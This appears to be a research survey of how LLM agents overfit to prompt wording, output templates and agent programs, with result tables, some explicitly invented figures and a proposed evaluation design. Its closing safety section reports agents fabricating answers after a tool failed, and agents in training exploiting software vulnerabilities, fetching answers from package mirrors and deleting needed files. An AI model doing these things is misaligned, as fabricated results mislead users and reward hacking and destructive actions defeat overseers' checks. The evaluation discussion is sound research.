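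A later comparison is less favourable to this kind of loss. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on ordinary language tasks and tried several ways of making them robust to rephrasing. Mixing paraphrases into the training data gave the highest accuracy. A contrastive loss and a consistency loss, which pushes the model to give the same output for every phrasing, rarely did as well. The result doesn't overturn the earlier study, because the models weren't agents and the contrastive loss was different, grouping prompts by their correct label instead of by their meaning. But it does make mixing paraphrases the sensible remedy to try first, since that needs no access to the model's internals.

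A drawback of mixing phrasings in training is that they can conflict. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* proposes another addition to varied training, a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities for equivalent actions under two versions of an interface. Adding the penalty worked better than varied training alone on kinds of change absent from the training data, though most of those changes involved tools.

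### Reworded goals in ALFWorld

Aissi and colleagues' models are now old and small, but newer agents have a similar weakness. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded only the goals in ALFWorld, leaving the household and its commands unchanged. They turned 226 goals into 6,554 paraphrases of 29 types. "Put a book in sidetable" might become "the sidetable is currently missing a book" or "put a novel in the end table".

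| Qwen2.5-7B agent | Original goals (%) | Reworded goals (%) | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 37% |
| PPO | 86.0 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 42% |
| GRPO | 75.8 | 50.9 | 24.9 | 33% |
| GiGPO | 95.8 | 61.8 | 34.0 | 35% |
| StraTA | 92.1 | 62.5 | 29.6 | 32% |

All four methods of reinforcement learning made the agent much better on reworded goals. Rewording the goals took about three to four times as many points off the trained agents' scores as off the untrained agent's, but about the same share of each agent's score on the original wording. Whether training made the agent more dependent on the original wording therefore depends on the measure.

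The trained agents handled paraphrases that added polite requests or adjectives well, but did very badly when a paraphrase renamed objects. When the goal used a synonym, the 7-billion-parameter agents typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. They could still match the synonym to the right object in a list almost 80% of the time, so the problem wasn't the meaning of the words. In the game, though, they often didn't pick up the object even when it was visible. With the original name, trained agents took a visible target on over 90% of the steps when they could have. With a synonym, that fell to between 20% and 56%, and some trained agents did worse than the untrained model's 41%.

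A synonym doesn't quite preserve information as the definition requires. An agent looking for a "novel" can't be sure that the book on the desk is the right object until it has checked the drawers for something called a novel. Some of the loss may therefore reflect reasonable caution.

Kim and colleagues dealt with the problem using software outside the model. The software compares each object name in the goal with the names the agent has seen so far, and substitutes the best match once a better one seems unlikely to turn up. This raised the GiGPO agent's success rate on reworded goals from 61.8% to 77.4% without further training.

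They also tested five larger or similar-sized models prompted with ReAct, which lost 21% to 46% of their scores. Written thoughts evidently don't prevent this kind of failure, but without a matching action-only version, we can't tell whether written thoughts reduce it.

### When training on one prompt makes a model steadier

Training on a single prompt doesn't always make a model more sensitive to wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction. Choi then tested each model with ten other instructions for the same task and took the standard deviation of the ten scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

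| Model | Before training | After training on a short instruction | After training on a detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The two smaller models became much steadier. For the 8-billion-parameter model, neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions was reliable.

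This result and that of Aissi and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies measure different things. Choi's ten test instructions don't include the one used in training. A model that scored 90% with its training instruction and exactly 60% with each of the test instructions would have a standard deviation of zero across those ten, despite having overfitted badly. Choi's task also has only two possible answers, and the tests varied the instruction rather than the whole layout.

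On a second task, judging products in search results, the conclusion depended on the scoring method. When Qwen3-8B wrote its answer, its sensitivity appeared to rise after training, from 1.2 to 1.4 or 1.7 points. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity fell from 1.4 to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. Over 99% of the written answers were valid labels, so bad formatting doesn't explain the disagreement. Differences of a few tenths of a point are probably too small to interpret.

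### Does a list of valid actions cause overfitting?

A prompt can also supply information that the agent comes to rely on. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 agents with reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. On average, the agents gained only about three points in environments they hadn't trained in. After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score on the WebShop shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

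BabyAI's prompt gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent comes to depend on this list, reasons less about the long term, and then can't produce valid actions elsewhere.

Their results make this doubtful. The 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. On ALFWorld the pattern reversed, and the smaller agent's score fell from 13.2 to 4.5 while the larger one's rose slightly. BabyAI also differs from most of the other environments in its rewards and in how strictly it checks actions, so the list is only one possible cause.

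Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BabyAI twice, with the same method and data. One agent saw the list of valid actions at every step, and the other saw only a few fixed examples of the action format.

| Agent | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without the list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Trained with the list | 32.1 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
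| Trained with examples only | 32.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 |

Taking the list away lowered the score of the agent trained with it by 4.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the agent trained without it and 8.5 for the untrained model. If training with the list had made the agent dependent on it, that agent should have lost the most. Adding a list to ALFWorld didn't help either trained agent.

The students conclude that the action list isn't the cause of poor transfer. Their evidence is reasonable for BabyAI, though limited to about 50 test games and one training run per agent, but it is very weak for transfer. A score of 1.3% on 80 ALFWorld games is a single success, so training could hardly have lowered it. They didn't test WebShop or the 7-billion-parameter model, where Xi and colleagues saw the large drop. Their training also added only five points on BabyAI, compared with about 25 in the original study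 for a model of the same size. The claim about action lists is therefore still unproven, and a proper test would have to repeat the WebShop experiment with and without the list.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

None of these experiments compares agents trained with and without a think-and-act template on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and no published study appears to have done so in full. The closest is *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), which used supervised fine-tuning and independently varied whether the training examples contained reasoning and whether the prompt stayed the same throughout.

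One of their tasks was Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The fixed prompt always called the moves up, down, left and right, while the varied prompts gave them random names in each example and explained those names. The test used new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The table gives success rates in percent, with the results for three sets of new names averaged.

| Training examples | Qwen, usual names | Qwen, new names | Llama, usual names | Llama, new names |
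|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| Reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 | 58 | 99 | 32 |
| Actions only, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 |

With a fixed prompt, reasoning reduced the gap from 98 points to 42 for Qwen and from 92 to 67 for Llama. This is the best evidence so far that learning to reason before acting can make an agent less dependent on its training prompt. But varying the prompt reduced the gap far more, and it worked almost as well without reasoning.

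To find out what the failing models were doing, Lin and colleagues also built a fake version of the game in which the prompt announced the new names but the software accepted only the old ones. The models trained on actions alone with a fixed prompt succeeded in 93% and 90% of these games. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instructions and kept using old names such as "up".

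In a card game, training with reasoning prevented nearly all of the drop in scores when the test prompt changed the card values. The models had learned that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, but the test prompt made these cards worth 5 or 7. Llama's score fell from 71% to zero when it was trained on answers alone, but only from 96% to 92% when it was trained with reasoning.

Several things keep this from being the missing test. The published prompt asks for think and answer tags, so the comparison seems to isolate the effect of the reasoning, not the template. The reasoning came from a stronger model that had already been trained on the task, and the data included only its correct solutions. Lin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its average score on the test conditions, which inflates every row's score. Renaming the moves changes the correct output, whereas changing the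 prompt formulation, as Aissi and colleagues use the term, changes only the input. RAGEN tested an input-only change by using new symbols in the Sokoban grid, and the agent without thinking scored higher.

### Designing the missing test

A direct test needs at least three agents, trained from the same model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The first writes only actions. The second always uses the same think-and-act template. The third also reasons before acting, but its output format, which is specified in the prompt, varies between examples and can be tags, JSON or labelled lines. Each agent gets a parser that can read its output.

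Apart from that instruction, all three train on a single prompt formulation. The tester then scores them on that formulation and on, say, five others that reorder, retag or paraphrase it. These should be fixed before anyone sees a result. For agent m, the gap is

Gₘ = score on the trained formulation − average score on the unseen ones,

and the effect of the fixed template on overfitting is G_action-only − G_fixed. The numbers below are invented.

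| Invented agent | Trained formulation | Unseen formulations | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 80 | 56 | 24 | 19 to 29 |
| Fixed template | 88 | 66 | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Varied template | 85 | 75 | 10 | 6 to 14 |

Here the fixed template adds 10 points on unseen prompts but narrows the gap by only 2 points. If the errors are independent, the interval for that 2-point reduction runs from about −5 to 9, so the result would be compatible with no effect on overfitting. The varied template narrows the gap by 14 points, with an interval of about 8 to 20, which would be evidence that varied output formats reduce overfitting.

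If the gap were clearly larger for the fixed-template agent than for the action-only agent, that would mean the agent had overfit to the template itself, as the Qwen team feared.

Testing two more agents would make the result easier to interpret. One would use the fixed template with an empty thinking block, to separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the reasoning. The other would write only actions but train on several prompt formulations. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this agent might beat all the others. If it does, a builder who wants robustness should vary the training prompts and choose the output format for other reasons.

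The tester should also run the untrained model on every formulation, since some may be harder than others. A stricter check is to train a separate agent on each of the other formulations. If that agent does as well on its formulation as the original agent does on its own prompt, the new formulation evidently contains everything the agent needs.

Small test sets are the main practical obstacle. ALFWorld's usual test has 134 games. With a success rate near 50%, one training run per agent and one unseen formulation, the difference between the two agents' gaps has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, assuming all four scores are independent. That margin is too wide for the test to detect most plausible effects.

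Using the same games for every agent and formulation lets the tester compare results game by game. This helps because prompts don't affect all tasks equally. Sadrieh found that a little over half of the variation on individual examples came from particular phrasings suiting particular examples. To get an interval for each gap, the tester can draw games at random with replacement, recompute every gap, and repeat this thousands of times, as Choi did with search queries. Choi treated the trained models as fixed, though. To support a claim about a training method, the tester also has to account for differences between training runs by training each agent several times and resampling the runs as well as the games.

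Training three agents five times each takes 15 training runs, and testing every trained agent on six formulations takes 90 evaluations. This is practical for a model with a few billion parameters. A builder who can't do this can rewrite an existing agent's prompt five ways and run the agent and its untrained base model on the same tasks. This will show how much the agent's performance could drop when someone edits the prompt, but not whether the template helped.

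## Testing the agent in software and with tools it was not trained on

An agent that handles a reworded prompt may still fail in a different agent program, because its tools and output format change as well as the wording. Some recent coding agents have lost most of their success rate after such a switch. The drop seems largest after supervised fine-tuning on runs from a single program, though several of the comparisons also differ in other respects.

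### What a new agent program changes

Suppose a coding agent wants to read the first 40 lines of a file. One invented program has a tool for this:

```
{"name": "view_file", "arguments": {"path": "app.py", "first": 1, "last": 40}}
```

Another offers only a shell, so the agent has to write a command:

```
{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"command": "sed -n '1,40p' app.py"}}
```

The file and its bug are the same in both programs, but an agent that has always used `view_file` may call it in the second program, where it doesn't exist. Even if the agent switches to the shell, the output may lack the line numbers the agent is used to.

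| Part of the program | Example of a change | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new rule about how to finish | The agent never submits its work |
| Tool names and schemas | A shell replaces the file viewer | Calls to a missing tool |
| Turn order | One call per turn instead of several | The program drops the extra calls |
| Output format | JSON calls instead of tags | The parser finds no action |
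| Context handling | The program deletes old observations | The agent repeats work it has already done |

Moving an agent to a new program can also raise its score. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a personal-assistant agent that completed 59.6% of its test tasks at least once in three attempts when it ran in a simple ReAct-style program, and 73.9% when it ran in a program called ZeroClaw. Because programs differ in quality, a change in score after a move doesn't by itself measure how much the agent depends on its old program.

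### Testing one change at a time

Running the untrained model in both programs helps to separate the two effects. For any program,

gain = trained model's score − untrained model's score.

If training raises an agent's score by 40 points in the program it was trained in and by 35 in a new one, most of what it learned carried over, whatever the raw scores are. If the score in the new program doesn't change, none of it carried over. If that score falls, training made the agent worse in the new program.

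To find out which part of a new program affects the agent's performance, the tester can start with the program the agent was trained on and swap in one part of the new program at a time.

| Set-up | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Home program | 60 |
| New system prompt only | 58 |
| New tool names and schemas only | 45 |
| New turn order only | 57 |
| New output format only | 50 |
| New context handling only | 55 |
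| New program | 15 |

The separate losses add up to 35 points, but the whole move loses 45, so combining the changes adds a further loss of 10. The tester should therefore also start from the new program and restore one old part at a time. Wang and Sang's repairs to the chat template and the parser show why, since neither repair helped without the other.

Some parts are hard to swap without changing others. Removing the file viewer, for instance, also means deleting its description from the system prompt. The tasks, step limit and token limit should stay the same across versions, and each version needs a parser that can read its tool calls.

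### One coding model in three programs

Peng and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs in real software, using three agent programs: OpenHands, mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI. OpenHands is full-featured, while mini-swe-agent has only a few basic tools. None of the models had trained on runs from Kimi-CLI. The table shows the percentage of bugs each model fixed.

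| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0 | Malformed calls | Malformed calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4 | 54.9 | 3.6 |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1 | 64.3 | 45.0 |

OpenSWE-32B, Orchard-SWE and Scale-SWE look equally good in OpenHands. In Kimi-CLI, OpenSWE-32B fixed 18 bugs and Orchard-SWE fixed 225. Scale-SWE's tool calls were malformed in every program except its own, so it has no valid score in the other two.

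The fall from 62.4% to 54.9% is less certain than the fall to 3.6%. The 62.4% comes from OpenSWE's developers, whereas Peng and colleagues measured the other two figures. *Orchard* also lists that 62.4% under OpenHands in one table and under a different program, SWE-Agent, in another. The 7.5-point gap on 500 tasks is only a little larger than chance could produce, and a difference in how the two groups ran the test could account for some of it, but neither could explain a fall to 3.6%.

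Peng and colleagues attribute Orchard-SWE's steadier scores to variety in its training data. They collected 107,185 runs using two agent programs, two teacher models and two sources of tasks. They also credit their training methods. One of these, a way of choosing which attempts to use in reinforcement learning, can't explain the scores of 62.1% and 64.3%, because they match those of the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

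OpenSWE-32B also builds on an older base model, Qwen2.5-32B, while Orchard-SWE builds on a Qwen3 model with native thinking. The newer base model may simply be better at using unfamiliar tools. Scores for both base models in Kimi-CLI would have helped to settle this by showing how much each training method added there.

Even Orchard-SWE lost 19.3 points between its best program and Kimi-CLI. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar programs remain a problem for it.

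### Changing only the program used in training

A smaller experiment in *Orchard* is much better evidence that training in one program causes the dependence. Peng and colleagues collected about 12,000 successful runs in each of two programs, using the same teacher model and source of tasks. They fine-tuned one model on each set in the same way and tested both models in both programs.

| Program used in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent (%) | Tested in OpenHands (%) |
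|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

Each column shows both models tested in the same program. The model trained in that program scored higher, by 30 points in mini-swe-agent and by 34.5 points in OpenHands.

Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 22.0% in OpenHands. Fine-tuning on 12,000 successful runs from mini-swe-agent therefore did not improve its performance in OpenHands, and may have made it slightly worse. The training improved the model's bug fixing only in mini-swe-agent.

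Peng and colleagues conclude that the model's skills depend on the format of tool calls, the structure of observations and the conventions of each turn. That is likely, but the experiment changed all of these at once, along with the tools, so it can't show how much of the loss a different output template would cause on its own.

The full Orchard-SWE model's results suggest that a modest amount of training in a second program can help a model a lot there. Only 11% of its collected runs came from OpenHands, yet it scored 62.1% in OpenHands, 8.6 points more than the model trained on OpenHands runs alone. The many extra runs from mini-swe-agent probably helped in OpenHands too, once the model had seen both programs. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the full model's training differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that much of the skill can transfer if the format doesn't interfere.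 Agent-FLAN, which included a small share of ReAct examples, also fits this idea.

### Supervised learning compared with reinforcement learning

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found a large difference between training methods. Their agents enter machine-learning competitions by writing code that trains a model, then saving its predictions in a submission file. Zhou and colleagues used SandMLE, a reinforcement-learning method, to train agents in a ReAct-style program, and compared them with agents fine-tuned on another model's runs.

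They then used two other programs, MLE-Agent and AIDE, to test all the agents on 62 competitions. The table shows the percentage of competitions in which each agent produced a valid submission.

| Model and program | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B in MLE-Agent | 27.4 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-14B in AIDE | 74.2 | 62.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B in MLE-Agent | 71.0 | 17.7 | 83.9 |
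| Qwen3-30B in AIDE | 59.7 | 66.1 | 77.4 |

In MLE-Agent, the larger supervised model produced 11 valid submissions, compared with 44 from the untrained model and 52 from the one trained by reinforcement learning. Something in the supervised model's training evidently made it worse at using MLE-Agent in particular. The untrained model's score shows that MLE-Agent isn't unusually difficult to use, and the competitions can't fully explain the result because the supervised model did well on the same ones in AIDE.

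The difference in training data, as well as the training method, could explain why the reinforcement-learning models worked better in other programs than the supervised models did. The supervised models were trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 60 tasks, whereas the reinforcement-learning models were trained on 848 synthetic tasks. Training on more varied tasks might have helped the supervised models too.

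The reward is another reason for caution, because an agent earned 0.3 out of a maximum of 1 just for producing a valid submission, which is what the table measures. Supervised training included no comparable reward. On a measure of how the submissions ranked against human competitors, the larger reinforcement-learning model scored 38.56 in MLE-Agent, compared with 29.12 for the untrained model. In AIDE, it did much better than the supervised model on valid submissions but barely better on this ranking measure, scoring 28.72 compared with 28.14.

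Another 0.1 of the reward depended on the share of steps in which the agent used think tags correctly. Rewarding this part of a template evidently didn't stop the agents from working in other programs. But the result doesn't show whether the tags helped, because there was no version trained without that reward to compare against.

A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on successful runs from the same 848 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also trained agents with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning, but they report results for those agents only in the ReAct-style program. Testing them in MLE-Agent would have shown whether reinforcement learning can reverse the harm from supervised learning.

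### Which changes break an agent

A tester has to change smaller things than the whole program to find out what an agent depends on. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, the study that renamed a key in the call format. They built an artificial set of 12 tools for looking up places, telephone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, and tested both models on 880 new questions.

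The changes fall into four tiers. "Perception" covers the wording of the request, the call format and the tool names. "Interaction" covers what the tools return, including errors. "Reasoning" covers changes to what the tools do and how they depend on each other. "Internalization" covers tasks that can't be solved and tasks from a new subject.

With nothing changed, the supervised model answered 82.3% of the questions correctly and the reinforcement-learning model 91.4%. The next table shows the percentage of that score each model kept. Where Lv and colleagues altered three tools in separate tests, the table gives the average.

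| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Request reworded or made less direct | 95 | 82 |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 91 | 67 |
| One key in the call format renamed | 99 | 101 |
| Tool results in a looser format | 100 | 99 |
| Tool name replaced with a random code | 79 | 94 |
| Familiar tool name with a new meaning | 61 | 75 |
| Error message naming a replacement tool | 70 | 98 |
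| Dependencies between tools reversed | 48 | 48 |
| New subject, with new tools and requests | 72 | 96 |

Both models handled the small format changes without trouble, but these tests were mild. The prompt stated the new key explicitly. The test with looser results changed only what the agent read, not what it had to write, and in the example given, "location: 116.35,40.22" became "location is 116.35,40.22". The results therefore don't conflict with *Orchard*, where a new program changed much more at once.

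Changes in what the tools did were more damaging. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name, but its description included an instruction not to use it for its old purpose, which a new tool now served. Both models sometimes called the old tool anyway, the supervised model more often. When an error message named a replacement, the supervised model often continued as though the original call had worked.

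Both models lost more than half their score when the dependencies changed. In training, an agent might use a place's name to find its coordinates, then use the coordinates to find a telephone number. The test reversed such steps, and the tool descriptions stated the change, but the models often followed the old order.

Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches an agent to read tool descriptions, while supervised learning teaches it to associate names with situations. Most of the results for tools support this, but the results for requests don't. When irrelevant text surrounded the request, the reinforcement-learning model scored 61.0% and the supervised model 75.2%, even though the reinforcement-learning model had started nine points ahead. In this test, the reinforcement-learning model handled new tools better than the supervised model but handled new wording worse. This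 may not hold generally, because each method had only one training run.

The paper also describes robustness as declining with more training, which is only partly true of the supervised model. In the test with familiar names, that model kept about 53% of its score after 200 training steps and 61% after 800, so stopping early would not have solved the robustness problem.

### Varying the training data

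Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, alters 30% of the supervised training examples. These examples contain changed tool names and descriptions, unexpected feedback followed by a correction, or a fatal error followed by a refusal.

This cut the supervised model's loss from 50.4% of its score to 4.1% on the tool whose familiar name had caused the most trouble. Varying only the names and descriptions cut it to 14.9%. The training data included changes similar to those in the test, but not the exact same ones. Raising the share of altered examples to 40% gave slightly worse results.

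DeepSeek varies its training on a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company builds imitation tools with the input formats, output structures and schemas of real software. It also trained the model by reinforcement learning in several versions of the coding program Claude Code and in other programs, including OpenCode, Pi and its own DeepSeek Harness.

On the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, scores rose with further training in both cases, so DeepSeek could train one model in many programs without progress stalling. But the individual curves appear to cover programs used in training, so they would show that the model can learn several interfaces at once, not that it can adapt to a new one. The results also don't show how much of the rise came from the variety of programs and how much from additional training.

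DeepSeek can split this training across separate runs. It merges the weights of models trained in different programs or configurations and starts the next round from the merged model. This could make varied training more manageable for other developers, though they would still have to run the agent in every program.

### One standard interface or many

A developer can keep one template and adapt each environment to it, instead of training the model to handle many interfaces. A wrapper translates the agent's usual actions into ones the environment accepts, and translates the results back. The ALIGN framework generates such wrappers automatically.

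This approach leaves the model unchanged, so it works even when the builder can't train it. Using the program that the model trained in also makes sense, since *Orchard* reports a 30-point advantage for doing so. A company that runs one agent on its own systems may never need anything else.

This approach requires a wrapper for every environment, which someone has to check and update when the underlying software changes. An error in a wrapper recurs in every run, as with the computer-use program that turned a small scroll down into a large scroll up. A wrapper can translate the agent's usual `view_file` into a shell command without losing anything, but if the new environment has a tool that the old template can't express, the agent can't use it.

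Standardizing also doesn't help people who run the model in software they choose themselves. The model's developer can't write a wrapper for every program users might pick, which is presumably why DeepSeek trains with so many of them.

Training an agent in several programs takes more work at the start, because each program needs its own working parser, tools and successful runs. Some teacher models also don't suit some programs. One of Orchard's teachers sometimes called tools that OpenHands didn't have, so Peng and colleagues had to discard those runs. They estimate that keeping 128 isolated environments open for 240 hours in their system costs $3,362 at ordinary cloud prices, or $673 on spare capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time. Neither figure includes the cost of running or training the model.

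The result of varied training is also less certain. A wrapper that works keeps the agent in familiar conditions, whereas varied training only makes it more likely to succeed in an unfamiliar program. *Orchard* also doesn't include a model trained on the same total number of runs from one program, so it can't show whether varied training reduces performance in that program.

Training can use a standard data format and still give the model varied practice. DeepSeek's training system takes runs from different programs and converts them into one common format for the software that updates the weights.

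For a single deployment, keeping the familiar interface is cheaper and probably safer. If other people will put the model into their own programs, training on several interfaces is worth the expense, just as training on several prompt formulations is worth it when users will write their own prompts. In both cases, the developer should reserve at least one program for testing only.

### Why safety tests have to include the agent program

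An agent will look harmless if it can't use the program it is tested in. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether OpenSWE-32B could carry out a long attack on a computer system, and tests it only in Kimi-CLI. The model fixes only 3.6% of ordinary bugs when run in Kimi-CLI, so it would probably fail at the attack too. The evaluator might conclude that it lacks the skill, although it fixes more than half of the same bugs when run in other programs.

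The software that runs an agent can also change what the agent tends to do. In *AURA-Eval*, agents took more unsafe actions when they no longer had to write a thought. A safety result from one set-up may therefore not apply to the same model in another.

Questionnaires are even further from real use. A tester describes a situation, asks the model what it would do, and treats the answer as evidence about its values or behaviour. Researchers argued in 2026 that such answers do not show how the model behaves inside an agent program. The argument is persuasive because a model answering a questionnaire reads a short description and writes one reply, while a model acting as an agent reads long tool results, chooses from real actions, and has to deal with the consequences over many turns.

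Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail and provided no alternative, so the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases. After 800 steps of supervised training on tasks that always had an answer, the model did so in 0.2%. In the examples the paper describes, the reinforcement-learning model reported that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer anyway. A questionnaire might miss this behaviour, because the same model might well answer no if asked in the abstract whether it should invent a result when a tool fails.

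Agents do some things only when they have the means and a reason. DeepSeek reports that during reinforcement learning its agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, obtained answers through package mirrors, and deleted files that their environments needed to run. A questionnaire about such actions offers the model no reward for taking them and no system to damage.

Questionnaires are still useful as a quick first check, since a model that openly endorses a harmful action deserves attention. A reassuring answer is much weaker evidence, so before relying on one, an evaluator should run the model in the program its users will have, with the same tools and permissions in an isolated copy of the system, and then in at least one other program. The evaluator should also give the agent harmless tasks that need the same skills. If it can't complete those, its failure to do anything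 dangerous is weak evidence that it is safe.
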